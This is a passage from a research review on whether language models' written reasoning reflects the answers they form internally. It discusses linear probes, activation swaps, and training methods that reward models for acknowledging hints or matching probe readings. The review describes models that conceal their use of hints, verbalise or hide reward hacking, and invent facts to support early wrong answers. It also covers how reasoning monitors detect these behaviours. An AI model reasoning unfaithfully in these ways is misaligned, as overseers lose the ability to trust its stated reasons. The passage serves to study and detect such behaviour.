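Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested Qwen3-14B on 750 questions that called for deduction, induction or abduction (finding the best explanation). At the last token of the prompt, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. But each type came from a different dataset, so a probe that only distinguished the datasets would have scored just as well. When the researchers removed everything in the activations that they could predict linearly from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to 33.5 percent, about the same as guessing.

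The experiment by Sahoo and colleagues shows that probe accuracy can't distinguish type from dataset when each type has its own dataset. It doesn't support their stronger conclusion that the probe detected only the format. Because type and dataset coincided exactly, removing every linear trace of the dataset also removed every linear trace of the type, so accuracy had to fall to chance whichever one the probe had detected.

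Cox and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate probe for each task, but a single word can still indicate the answer. In a set of sentences about historical events, the answer is almost always "yes" when "iPhone" appears, and a classifier that only counted words could learn that. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, therefore compares each probe with classifiers given only the words of the question and simple facts about it, such as its length, subject and expected difficulty. Kazei counts only the probe's advantage over the best of these classifiers as information from inside the model.

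On 784 factual questions, a probe before the first word of Qwen3-1.7B's response predicted whether the answer would be correct only 2.4 points better than the best of these classifiers, which is within the noise. It did 7.4 points better at predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, and for Gemma 2 2B this advantage was 16.3 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, even the correctness probe did 21 to 25 points better on two standard sets of questions. So this control doesn't invalidate probe results in general. Kazei's probes predicted correctness and refusal, but the same comparison would also work for a probe that predicts the answer itself. Cox and colleagues don't report one.

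For some questions, a property of the question is also the answer. Cox and colleagues trained probes that seem to find general concepts, such as "implausible", and they think it's reasonable to call such a concept the answer when it's enough to settle the question. That seems right for a model asked whether a sentence is plausible, but the model might represent the sentence as implausible whatever it was asked. To find out, researchers could ask something else about the same sentences, such as whether they mention a city, and see whether the probe still separates the plausible ones from the implausible ones.

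### The word about to be written

When a model considers several possible answers, it writes their names, and just before each name its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested how far this can mislead an answer probe. They used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which every candidate answer appears once in the problem, in the same role and at a random place, so surface features don't reveal the correct one. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7 percent of the puzzles when asked to write out its reasoning.

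A probe recovered the answer 18 percent of the time, about chance, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy rose to 39 percent four tokens before the answer and 86 percent one token before, then fell back to 39 percent two tokens after. The probe seemed to detect that the model was about to write the answer. If so, it should detect a wrong candidate just before the model writes one.

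To test this, Han and colleagues took correct responses in which the model named a wrong candidate before it had named the right one. At the token just before that wrong name, they trained the same kind of probe, which they call a reader, on two different targets, the candidate about to be named and the final answer. The reader gives candidate $k$ the score

$$s_k = (Ux)^{\top}(V a_k)$$

where $x$ is the activation and $a_k$ is the model's own representation of the candidate. The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce each of these to four numbers, and the candidate with the highest score is the prediction.

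The two targets have different chance levels. If a puzzle has $K$ candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds $1/K$ of the time. The candidate about to be named is always a wrong one here, so a reader that had learned only to avoid the right answer would succeed $1/(K-1)$ of the time. Han and colleagues subtract these levels and call the remaining difference the emission gap:

$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \Big[\mathrm{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{K-1}\big]\Big] - \Big[\mathrm{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{K}\big]\Big]$$

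Here $M$ is the candidate about to be named, $F$ is the final answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over puzzles. The table gives the accuracies, with chance accuracy in brackets.

| Model and task | Candidate about to be named | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) |

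For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, the gap is about 0.70. The evidence from Logical Deduction is weaker, because only 61 responses met the original condition and the researchers had to include some in which the right answer had already appeared. With shuffled labels, or at random positions in the text, the readers performed at about chance. On DecisionDepth, the wrong candidate was readable more than 90 percent of the time from layer 20 of 32 onward, not just at Qwen's last layer, where the model has to prepare the next token. Readability of the final answer stayed near chance at every layer tested.

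A low score for the final answer could also mean that the reader was too weak to find it. To check, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding the correct candidate's representation to each activation, then retrained the reader. The reader recovered the final answer 97.5 percent of the time with the signal at full strength, 31.7 percent at a tenth of that strength and 24.9 percent at a thirtieth. Without the planted signal, the figure was 22.1 percent, so if Qwen held the answer in this form, its own signal was very faint. Qwen could also have held the answer in another form, which this check doesn't test for. On Logical Deduction, the reader missed the planted signal at a tenth of full strength, so its failure to find the real answer there is weaker evidence that the answer was absent.

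They also trained larger readers on Qwen's activations from before the reasoning. The largest, with 6.3 million parameters, learned 95.9 percent of its training answers, but no reader got more than 19.3 percent of new puzzles right, compared with 17.6 percent by chance.

DecisionDepth seems to be one of the multi-step problems whose answers form during the writing, which may explain why the final answer was hard to read early. The more useful finding is that a reader can almost perfectly recover a candidate answer that the model isn't going to choose. This problem mainly affects readings taken within the reasoning, since the word after the colon normally starts an explanation, not an answer. The late appearance of answers in some tasks, such as those Xu and colleagues studied, could partly reflect the model preparing to write them.

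### Changing the next name

Han and colleagues also found that changing the name the model was about to write almost never changed its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, they replaced the activation just before a mention of one wrong candidate with the activation from just before a mention of another candidate in the same response. The model then named the other candidate in 70 percent of 397 cases, but its final answer changed in 0.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent when the researchers replaced nothing. When they used an activation from a random position instead, the model named the other candidate in 8.6 percent of cases. An activation from a second mention of the original candidate almost always left the name unchanged.

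This fits the idea that the model was only going through the options when it named the wrong candidate. Han and colleagues treat the experiment as exploratory because they had not decided beforehand how small a change in the final answer would count as no change. They also point out that the full activation must contain what the model needs to write the next name, so the first half of the result is roughly what anyone would expect. The model also still had the whole puzzle in its prompt, so it could recover from a misplaced name.

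The researchers had earlier tried to steer the model by pushing its activations in the direction that most raised the reader's score for a different candidate. As a check, they pushed at the point where the model was about to write its final answer, where a working method should change the answer. This changed none of 400 answers, although pushing just before a wrong candidate changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the steering. The same check would have made the failure to steer GPT-OSS 20B easier to interpret.

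### When the final answer is easier to read

The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU with its reasoning mode on. They used an attention reader over the whole text so far, like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, and trained it to predict the model's final letter and the next option letter to appear within 64 tokens. They tested only positions where the two letters differed. At layer 22, the reader beat a constant guess by 62.8 points on the final answer and by 23.0 points on the next letter. Before the model had mentioned any option letter, the advantage on the final answer was already 40.2 points.

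There is good evidence that this reader was picking up the model's own answer. On the 102 questions Qwen3-8B got wrong, the reader gave the model's wrong answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct one 11.5 percent, so it had not simply learned to solve the questions. Copying the most recently mentioned letter would have beaten a constant guess by only 17.5 points.

The reversal doesn't show that the model had its answer before reasoning. A position before the first option letter can come well into the reasoning, after the model has written out the content of the right option or worked it out in words. The final answer is also easier to read than the next letter, because it stays the same throughout a response while the next letter changes. In a separate test at the end of the prompt, a small reader got 26.6 percent on MMLU, where chance is 25 percent, although it recovered an answer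 planted at a tenth of full strength 88.2 percent of the time. The attention probes on DeepSeek-R1 could often read MMLU answers at that point, but they were a different kind of probe and the model was far larger.

An earlier attempt on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shows why shuffled labels are useful. The next option was again much easier to read than the final one, at 79.4 against 30.3 percent. But a reader trained on shuffled next-option labels scored 42.6 percent instead of the expected third, because models tend to discuss options in order. Han and colleagues therefore didn't count this result as support.

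### A probe that fails to train

The DecisionDepth and MMLU experiments differed in model, task, positions and reader, so any of these could have caused the reversal. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by running Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks with the same method. On DecisionDepth, the attention reader failed to learn the next mention. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 readers reduced their error on the training data. For Qwen3-8B, one of the three readers at each layer ended with a higher error than it started with. The researchers had decided beforehand not to compute statistics if the training check failed, so they computed none for this half of the comparison.

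On MMLU, the result for Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer, by 35.6 points at layer 19. This result is exploratory because the readers had failed an earlier training check and the researchers wrote new rules before scoring it. If it holds, the same model showed opposite orders on the two tasks, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. The task, the positions, the reader and the use of reasoning mode remain possible causes.

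The failed probes don't show that the next mention was absent from the activations. A low score is evidence of absence only if the probe would have found the information had it been there. A probe that hasn't even learned its training examples gives no reason to think so, since its settings may be wrong or its training may have stalled. On DecisionDepth, a simpler probe had already recovered the next candidate from Qwen3.5-4B 96.6 percent of the time. It had an easier job, reading just before the name with reasoning mode off, but its success shows how little one could infer from the attention probe's failure. The same caution applies to the 14-billion-parameter R1 model, where attention probes failed at most layers.

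### Does an early answer make the reasoning unfaithful?

Even if a probe passes every control and interventions show that the model uses the early answer, an early answer may be harmless on an easy question, such as the one about the iPhone. The model's reasoning and its answer can both come from what it worked out while reading the question.

Tests that corrupt the reasoning can make such a model look worse than it is. Cox and colleagues point out that if a model has already computed the right answer and there is a mistake in its scratchpad, it must either give that answer or follow the mistake. Users probably want the right answer, but the test counts giving it as unfaithful. They also argue that when computation is limited, it is of little benefit for a confident model to work everything out again.

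Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found that whether a model admits using a hint doesn't depend on whether its reasoning changes its confidence in the answer. When a hint had changed a model's answer, they measured its confidence in that answer after each reasoning step. On hard science questions, QwQ-32B was confident in the hinted answer throughout, even in responses that credited the hint. In some smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, confidence in the hinted answer rose during the reasoning, although the reasoning never admitted using the hint. Whether confidence stays flat or rises is therefore poor evidence of whether the reasoning is faithful.

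METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether a reader can still learn what the model did. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gave Claude and Qwen models maths problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to each answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out, for example by counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. In 21,272 responses where the model couldn't decode the clue without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the decoding nor mentioned the clue.

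When the model could decode the clue at once, its reasoning was often unfaithful by the same standard. Even so, from the reasoning alone, another model, OpenAI's o3, detected 99.3 percent of the cases where the first model had used a clue, and about 99 percent of those with the easiest clues. It wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of responses written without a clue.

These rates may be too optimistic for ordinary use. METR had to prompt the models strongly to use the clues, which made their reasoning unusual. The responses with clues were also all to problems the model couldn't solve, while those without were to problems it sometimes could, so the detector may have partly picked up on the failure to solve the problem. METR expects that simpler behaviour, such as letting an applicant's ethnicity influence a CV review, may leave no trace in the reasoning. An early answer can be such a case, since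 the model can reach it without writing anything.

Early answers are most concerning when they're wrong. When Cox and colleagues steered models toward wrong answers, the models often invented facts to support them. The researchers think relying on an early belief saves effort when the belief is right but leads to invented premises or unsupported conclusions when it's wrong. Steering creates false beliefs artificially, so these results don't show how often models invent support for wrong answers on their own.

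Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for a similar pattern without steering. As a stand-in for the model's early belief, they used the probabilities it gives each option when it answers directly. Their main example is Mistral 7B on commonsense questions, where reasoning lowered accuracy from 71.1 to 69.0 percent. Questions the model confidently got wrong mostly stayed wrong after reasoning.

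To find out where these errors arose, Wan and colleagues had four other models judge which answer each piece of reasoning supported. The more confidently wrong Mistral had been at the start, the more of its errors came from reasoning that supported the wrong answer, rather than from a failure to follow the reasoning.

This evidence is only correlational. A model that lacks a fact will tend to make the same mistake whether it answers directly or reasons first, even if the early answer has no influence on the text. The pattern would still be a problem for anyone relying on the reasoning to catch errors. When Mistral was confident at the start, it wrote less, argued more for the option it had settled on, and gave fewer reasons against the others.

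## What faithfulness training rewards and what it could change inside a model

A model with a wrong early answer often writes reasoning that supports the mistake, so it would help if training could weaken early answers or at least make the model disclose them. Most training methods reward something researchers can check in the model's text or answers, such as whether the text mentions a hint, and don't measure the early answer. Researchers know little about how this training affects the activations at the pre-reasoning position, but the way each method works gives some clues.

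### How training reaches the end of the prompt

In supervised fine-tuning, researchers adjust a model's weights to make chosen responses more probable. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of a response, including its reasoning and its answer, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the response so far. The model predicts $y_1$ from the activation at the colon. If the response starts with reasoning, $y_1$ is a word like "The", and no term in the loss depends directly on whether the colon holds the answer. Training can still change the early answer indirectly, because later tokens attend to the colon and because the model uses the same weights at every position. If the response is only an answer, $y_1$ is that answer, and training directly rewards the model for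 having it ready.

Reinforcement learning is similar in this respect, except that the model writes the responses itself and training makes the high-reward ones more probable.

### What the main methods reward

One approach is to teach a model to acknowledge hints. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for questions where a hint had switched Llama 3.1 8B to a wrong answer without the model saying so. They had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the reasoning the model had written without the hint, so that it credited the hint and gave the hinted answer, and then fine-tuned the model on the edited text. For kinds of hint that weren't in this training, the share of hint-driven answers in which the model acknowledged the hint rose from 8 to 43 percent. It reached 94 percent after a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded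 the model for following hints to wrong answers. At that point, 6 percent of its responses followed a hint without acknowledging it, compared with 88 percent for a model that had received only the reinforcement learning.

The edited examples keep the hinted answer, so this training doesn't push the model to stop forming that answer early. Turpin and colleagues didn't measure activations, but they note that the hints are simple enough to follow without reasoning. After the reinforcement learning, the model followed them more than 99 percent of the time, so the hinted answer was probably available at the colon. A model could also learn to mention every hint it sees. Before the reinforcement learning, the model correctly left out 97 percent of the hints that hadn't affected it, but by the end it mentioned nearly all of them.

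Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond as if a hint weren't there, rather than to admit to using it. This nearly eliminated the influence of the kind of hint used in training and reduced biased reasoning from eight other kinds by an average of 37 percent. Half of the consistency examples contained only an answer, so they directly trained what the model computes at the end of the prompt, rewarding it for immediately giving the answer it would have given without the hint. This could make early answers stronger while making them less biased. When the researchers trained on answers alone, biased reasoning from other kinds of hint still fell by 30 percent. That fits the idea that an early answer shapes the reasoning, but the training may simply have made the model less sensitive to hints everywhere, and the researchers measured only its responses.

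*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applies the same idea to the residual stream. The researchers trained the model's activations on a prompt with biasing text added to match those on the clean prompt. Doing this at every token made the model's behaviour diverge, so they used only tokens at the end of the prompt. This trains the pre-reasoning state about as directly as possible, but their aim was to stop models from flattering users or giving in to requests designed to get around their safety training. If the model computed an answer before reasoning on the clean prompt, this training would also leave that early answer in place. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares four consistency methods, some applied to the output and others inside the model, and its main tests also measure sycophancy and unsafe responses.

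In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that helps another language model, the simulator, predict how the answer would change if the question changed. For example, if the question contains a hint, the simulator may have to predict what the model would answer without it. If the reasoning misleads the simulator, the model rewrites the reasoning to state the hint's influence, and training makes the new version more likely and the old one less likely. They tested GPT-OSS 120B on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The simulator caught 12 percent of hint-driven answers before training and 87 percent after, with false alarms below 3 percent.

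A simulator that saw the model's answers but not its reasoning did about as well before training as after. Hase and Potts conclude that the improvement on hints came from changes in the reasoning text, not in the answers. Their method encourages this because they mixed the model's existing answers to the changed questions into training to keep those answers stable. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's donut and says they think the answer is no. Before training, the model says no without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it argues that eating the donut was inconsiderate and writes that it would say yes, but then says no to match the user's view. This account is more honest, but in both cases the model could have computed "no" before it began reasoning.

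The training hardly helped with hints that argue against an option. On a score that balances detections against false alarms, Qwen3-235B improved from 34 to 72 percent for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 percent for hints against one. The model may have learned to report a familiar kind of influence rather than to report on its computation in general. Hase and Potts evaluate the method using the model's text and answers, not its activations.

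Researchers can also reward the truncation and corruption scores themselves. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and picked the ones with the highest and lowest scores, $y_w$ and $y_l$. They then used direct preference optimization, which reduces the loss

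$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model in training gives a text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the high-scoring text becomes more probable relative to the low-scoring one. It depends only on the probabilities of the two texts, so a change in writing style can reduce it as much as a change in how the model reaches its answer. The targeted score rose in 29 of 30 combinations of model, dataset and score, though usually by a few hundredths on a scale from −1 to 1.

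Sun and colleagues read the examples that improved most in Qwen 2.5 7B. Two stood out only on the truncation test. In both, the model revealed the key information early in its original reasoning, but after training it went through the options first. One question was how we can see that fur colour is inherited. The original reasoning starts by explaining that parents pass the colour on, which points straight to "kittens look like their parents". Cutting off a third of it didn't affect the answer. After training, the same cut lowered the answer's probability by 0.96.

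Sun and colleagues describe this as less post-hoc rationalisation. The model may still have computed the answer by the colon both times and only written it later. If so, it no longer fell back on that answer when the text was incomplete. This is a single example, chosen because its score changed so much. Eight other examples stood out only on the corruption test, mainly because the reasoning had become shorter. Less repetition presumably leaves the model fewer chances to recover from a mistake.

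Sun and colleagues compute one of their scores by changing the model's weights. They briefly retrain the model to forget the knowledge in one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes. This can't show when the model used that knowledge. A model that forgets when Apple released the iPhone can neither spot the anachronism at once nor work it out in writing. They leave studying the model's internal reasoning to future work.

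Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only a correct final answer. In its summary of a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Anthropic suggests that this might make reasoning more faithful, because harder problems could teach a model to rely on its reasoning and so to mention the hints it uses. The researchers trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems. Its faithfulness score at first rose by a relative 63 percent on one set of questions and 41 percent on another, then levelled off at 28 percent on MMLU and 20 percent on GPQA. A correct early answer earns the same reward as one the model works out in writing, so this training does little to discourage early answers that are right. The summary reports no measurements of the model's internal computation.

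Other results on reinforcement learning disagree. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) scored how much the answer depends on individual steps, and reported 88 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini on school maths problems and below 18 percent for most general-purpose models. Both studies compare models that may differ in more than their training for reasoning. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that tampers with the reasoning, links reinforcement learning to lower faithfulness. *FaithRL* (2026) reports no meaningful gain from standard reinforcement learning, but its measure compares each sentence with a reference solution, and a model could write every step of that solution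 correctly after already having the answer.

### Three possible changes inside the model

When training raises a model's faithfulness score, the model may still reach its answers as it did before, with only the text changed. This would be a reporting change. The training could also have caused one of two reasoning changes. The model may still form an early answer but now follow its reasoning when the two disagree, so the early answer has less influence. Or it may have stopped forming an early answer, and now work out during the reasoning even the answers it used to reach immediately.

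The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for questions the original model could answer without reasoning. In the swap, researchers replace the activation at the colon with one from a question that has the opposite answer, then let the model write its reasoning.

| Measurement after training | Only the text changes | The early answer loses influence | No early answer forms |
|---|---|---|---|
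| New probe fitted at the colon | Reads the answer as well as before | Reads the answer as well as before | Reads it much less well |
| Swap at the colon | Flips as many answers as before | Flips fewer | Flips few or none |
| Steering along the original answer direction | Works as before | Works less well | May still work |
| Attribution to the reasoning | About the same | Higher | Higher |
| Accuracy without reasoning | Same | Same or slightly lower | Much lower |

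Researchers can't use a probe to determine whether an early answer has lost influence, or attribution to determine whether the model still forms one. They can separate all three hypotheses by using the probe and the swap together. Steering is less useful here because later layers may still respond to an answer direction that the model no longer uses. Pushing along that direction might flip the answer and lead researchers to wrongly conclude that the model still had an early answer of its own.

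Training could also change the early answer without reducing its influence, which is a likely result of consistency training. If a model learns to ignore a professor's suggestion, the activations at the colon may encode the model's own choice rather than the professor's. A probe trained on the model's final answers could have the same AUC as before, because it could predict the new answer as well as it predicted the old one. To notice the change, researchers would have to compare the probe's predictions for the same question with and without the hint.

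### A before-and-after experiment

To test these hypotheses, researchers could train two copies of one open-weight model. One copy would get the faithfulness training, and the other, the control, would get the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary responses written by the original model. Chua and colleagues used a control of this kind, and the control training alone reduced biased reasoning from the trained hint by 28 percent. Without the control, they would have credited that part of the effect to consistency training.

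All three models would answer the same yes-or-no questions without hints. Before any training, the researchers would have the original model answer each question ten times without reasoning. They could call a question easy if the model answers it correctly at least nine times. Some questions will meet that standard by luck, so the researchers should measure accuracy again on new runs. Separating easy questions from hard ones matters because the model may not compute an answer to a hard question before it reasons, which would leave training no early answer to remove.

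At the colon, the researchers would apply two probes to each trained copy. The transferred probe is fitted to the original model and used unchanged, while the refitted probe is fitted to the copy's own activations and final answers. If only the refitted probe succeeds, the answer is still there but represented in a different direction. If both fail, and the refitted probe can find an answer that the researchers plant in the activations, the original answer may be gone. The researchers should also choose the layer using separate questions and check that a classifier using only the words of the question does worse than the probes.

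The swap needs its own baseline, because an activation from any other prompt could disrupt the model. Researchers could get one by swapping in an activation from a different question with the same answer. They should also repeat the swap at the last several tokens of the prompt. The model might store copies of its answer there, in which case changing the activation at the colon alone would have little effect even if the model relied on an early answer.

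Suppose 600 of 1,000 questions are easy, and the researchers use half of these to fit probes and half to test them. The numbers in this table are made up and cover only the 300 easy test questions.

| Invented results | Original model | Control | Faithfulness-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred probe (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Refitted probe (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Answers flipped by the swap | 40% | 38% | 12% |
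| Answers flipped by the baseline swap | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Share of the gradient on the reasoning | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy without reasoning | 96% | 95% | 93% |

The early answer is still present in the faithfulness-trained model. The transferred probe's AUC falls by 0.23, compared with 0.07 in the control, but the refitted probe reads the answer almost as well as before. The early answer does have less influence on the final one, since the swap flips 12 percent of answers, compared with 38 percent in the control. With 300 questions, the margin of error on this 26-point difference is about 7 points. The gradient has also moved toward the reasoning, though this could be just because the model writes more.

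Other results would support the other hypotheses. If the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.60 and accuracy without reasoning fell to 58 percent, the model would have mostly stopped forming early answers to these questions. If the swap still flipped 37 percent and the probe results stayed the same, a higher score on the hint test would probably come only from changes in the written reasoning.

The researchers would need to analyze easy and hard questions separately, because pooling them would dilute the effect. Suppose that on the hard questions, the refitted probe has an AUC of about 0.6 in all three models, and the swap flips 5 percent of answers in both trained copies. If the researchers pooled 200 hard test questions with the 300 easy ones, the difference between the copies in the share of answers flipped would shrink from 26 percentage points on the easy questions alone to 16. With a larger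 share of hard questions, they could miss the effect altogether. They would also need to train each copy several times, since a single run may come out unusually high or low. Chua and colleagues averaged over eight runs for each model.

A brief literature search found no study that makes this comparison for the final answer, although one may exist. Some researchers have trained models with rewards based on probes, and others have masked gradients or attention to weaken the direct path from question to answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) comes close to this comparison because it uses probes to detect when a model has settled on an answer and trains the model to reason more faithfully. But those probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so their scores can't show whether the trained model still has the answer at the colon.

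## Training a model until its reasoning matches what probes read

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) seem to have come closest to that experiment in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. On three short tasks, they rewarded models when their text agreed with what probes read, then checked whether the text or the probe readings had changed. They conclude that training changed how the models reason in one task and mostly how they report their reasoning in the other two. The probes read strategies, such as whether a model gets a sum by adding the numbers it has just written. They don't read the final answer before the reasoning, so the results bear on early answers only indirectly.

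### Two yes-or-no labels

For each task, Hong and colleagues picked one strategy and gave every response two labels. The internal label is 1 if an interpretability tool detects that the model used the strategy, and the text label is 1 if the written reasoning shows it. A response counts as faithful if its two labels match, even if its answer is wrong.

The score, which they call CoT-Interpretability Alignment, is stricter than the share of matches. Let $n_{11}$ be the share of responses where both labels are 1, $n_{10}$ the share where only the internal label is 1, $n_{01}$ the share where only the text label is 1, and $n_{00}$ the share where both are 0. Then

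$$F_1^+ = \frac{2n_{11}}{2n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}}, \qquad F_1^- = \frac{2n_{00}}{2n_{00}+n_{10}+n_{01}}, \qquad \text{CIA} = \frac{F_1^+ + F_1^-}{2}$$

On two-digit multiplication, Qwen3-8B used and showed the strategy in 58.4 percent of its responses, used it without showing it in 7.9 percent, showed it without using it in 23.6 percent, and did neither in 10.2 percent. $F_1^+$ is 116.8 divided by 148.3, or 0.79, and $F_1^-$ is 20.4 divided by 51.9, or 0.39. Their average is 0.59.

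Averaging the two parts keeps a common label from hiding failures on a rare one. When the same model answered questions with hints, its labels matched in 81 percent of responses, but it scored only 0.586 because nearly all the matches were responses that neither used nor mentioned the hint. If the two labels had been equally common but unrelated, the score would have been about 0.50.

### What the probes read, and where

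The first task uses two-hop questions, such as who the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse is. The strategy is to go through the bridge entity, Justin Bieber, which the prompt tells the model to name. Hong and colleagues trained probes on one-step questions to predict the first token of the answer from the activation at the last token of the subject's name. They applied these probes to the two-hop questions at the end of "Hailey Bieber", both in the question and where the model repeats the name in its first reasoning step. If the probes detect the bridge entity in either place, the internal label is 1.

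The second task uses questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with an added sentence suggesting a wrong option. Here the strategy is using this hint. The researchers trained a probe to detect when the hint had raised the probability of the suggested option by more than 0.1. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The paper's main text places the probe at the last token of the hint, but the appendix places it at the answer letter the model writes. The appendix is probably right, since the researchers had to leave out responses with no answer letter. A reading at the answer letter comes after all the reasoning and may partly reflect what the model has just written.

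In the multiplication task, the model must write two partial products and add them. For 39 × 44, these are 156 and 1,560, which make 1,716. The model follows the strategy if it gets the sum from the written numbers instead of recalling the product. To test this, Hong and colleagues changed one partial product by up to 9 as the model wrote, then changed the other in a second run. If 156 becomes 159, a model that adds the written numbers should write 1,719. They labelled a response as following the strategy if the sum matched the changed numbers in at least one of the two runs. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the token just before the sum. The text label is 1 if the written partial products add up to the written answer.

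Only the two-hop probe is applied before the reasoning starts, and it tests for an intermediate step, called the bridge. Its second reading comes just before the model names the bridge, so it may only detect the upcoming word.

### Where the models started

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, with Qwen's long thinking mode switched off. Gemma had both the lowest starting score, 0.448 on two-hop questions, and the highest, 0.759 on multiplication.

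On two-hop questions, 32 to 54 percent of responses had a text label of 1 and an internal label of 0, usually because the text named a bridge that the probe didn't find. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reached their answers by a shortcut. With hints, Llama and Gemma mostly had the opposite mismatch. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 23 to 29 percent of the cases where it had influenced the answer. In multiplication, Qwen and Gemma often wrote partial products that added up correctly but, when the researchers changed one of these products, gave a sum that didn't reflect the change.

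Llama's main failure in multiplication was instead an addition error. In 26 percent of its responses, the sum depended on the written numbers but didn't equal their total. Qwen made the same kind of mistake on 62 × 79, where it correctly wrote 558 and 4,340 but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. The score counts this as unfaithful, although the model apparently followed its written steps and got one digit wrong. A model can therefore score higher by getting better at addition, without its reasoning becoming more faithful.

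The text label for hints has a related weakness. The judge counts any sign that the model was aware of the hint, even if the model rejects the hint. Qwen was asked for the price of one lemon when five cost $2.00. It calculated $0.40 and told the user that their initial thought of $0.10 was incorrect, so the text label is 1. If the probe correctly finds that the hint had no influence, the two labels disagree, and a truthful remark about the hint lowers the score.

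### Rewarding agreement

Hong and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each training question and gave each response $y$ the reward

$$r(y) = r_{\text{base}}(y) + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}\big(B_{\text{CoT}}(y) = B_{\text{INT}}(y)\big)$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ is the reward for a correct answer, $B_{\text{CoT}}$ and $B_{\text{INT}}$ are the text and internal labels, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. They set $\lambda$ to 1. Without the accuracy term, a model could earn the reward by always recalling its answer and never pretending otherwise, or by always naming the same wrong bridge.

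They compared three training methods. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model on every response whose labels match, regardless of accuracy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pairs the three highest-reward responses with the three lowest-reward ones. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, raises the probability of responses whose reward is above the average for the same question. The table gives the results of the best method for each model and task.

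| Task | Model | Best method | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop facts | Llama 3.1 8B | Rejection sampling | 0.467 → 0.587 | 20.0% → 26.9% |
| Two-hop facts | Qwen3-8B | Rejection sampling | 0.511 → 0.712 | 27.4% → 26.8% |
| Two-hop facts | Gemma 2 9B | Rejection sampling | 0.448 → 0.689 | 32.9% → 33.2% |
| Hinted MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 0.595 → 0.689 | 69.7% → 69.0% |
| Hinted MMLU | Qwen3-8B | DPO | 0.586 → 0.707 | 80.8% → 80.3% |
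| Hinted MMLU | Gemma 2 9B | DPO | 0.574 → 0.729 | 74.9% → 73.4% |
| Multiplication | Llama 3.1 8B | Rejection sampling | 0.587 → 0.692 | 34.7% → 46.0% |
| Multiplication | Qwen3-8B | DPO | 0.590 → 0.678 | 76.3% → 84.7% |
| Multiplication | Gemma 2 9B | DPO | 0.759 → 0.870 | 62.9% → 78.8% |

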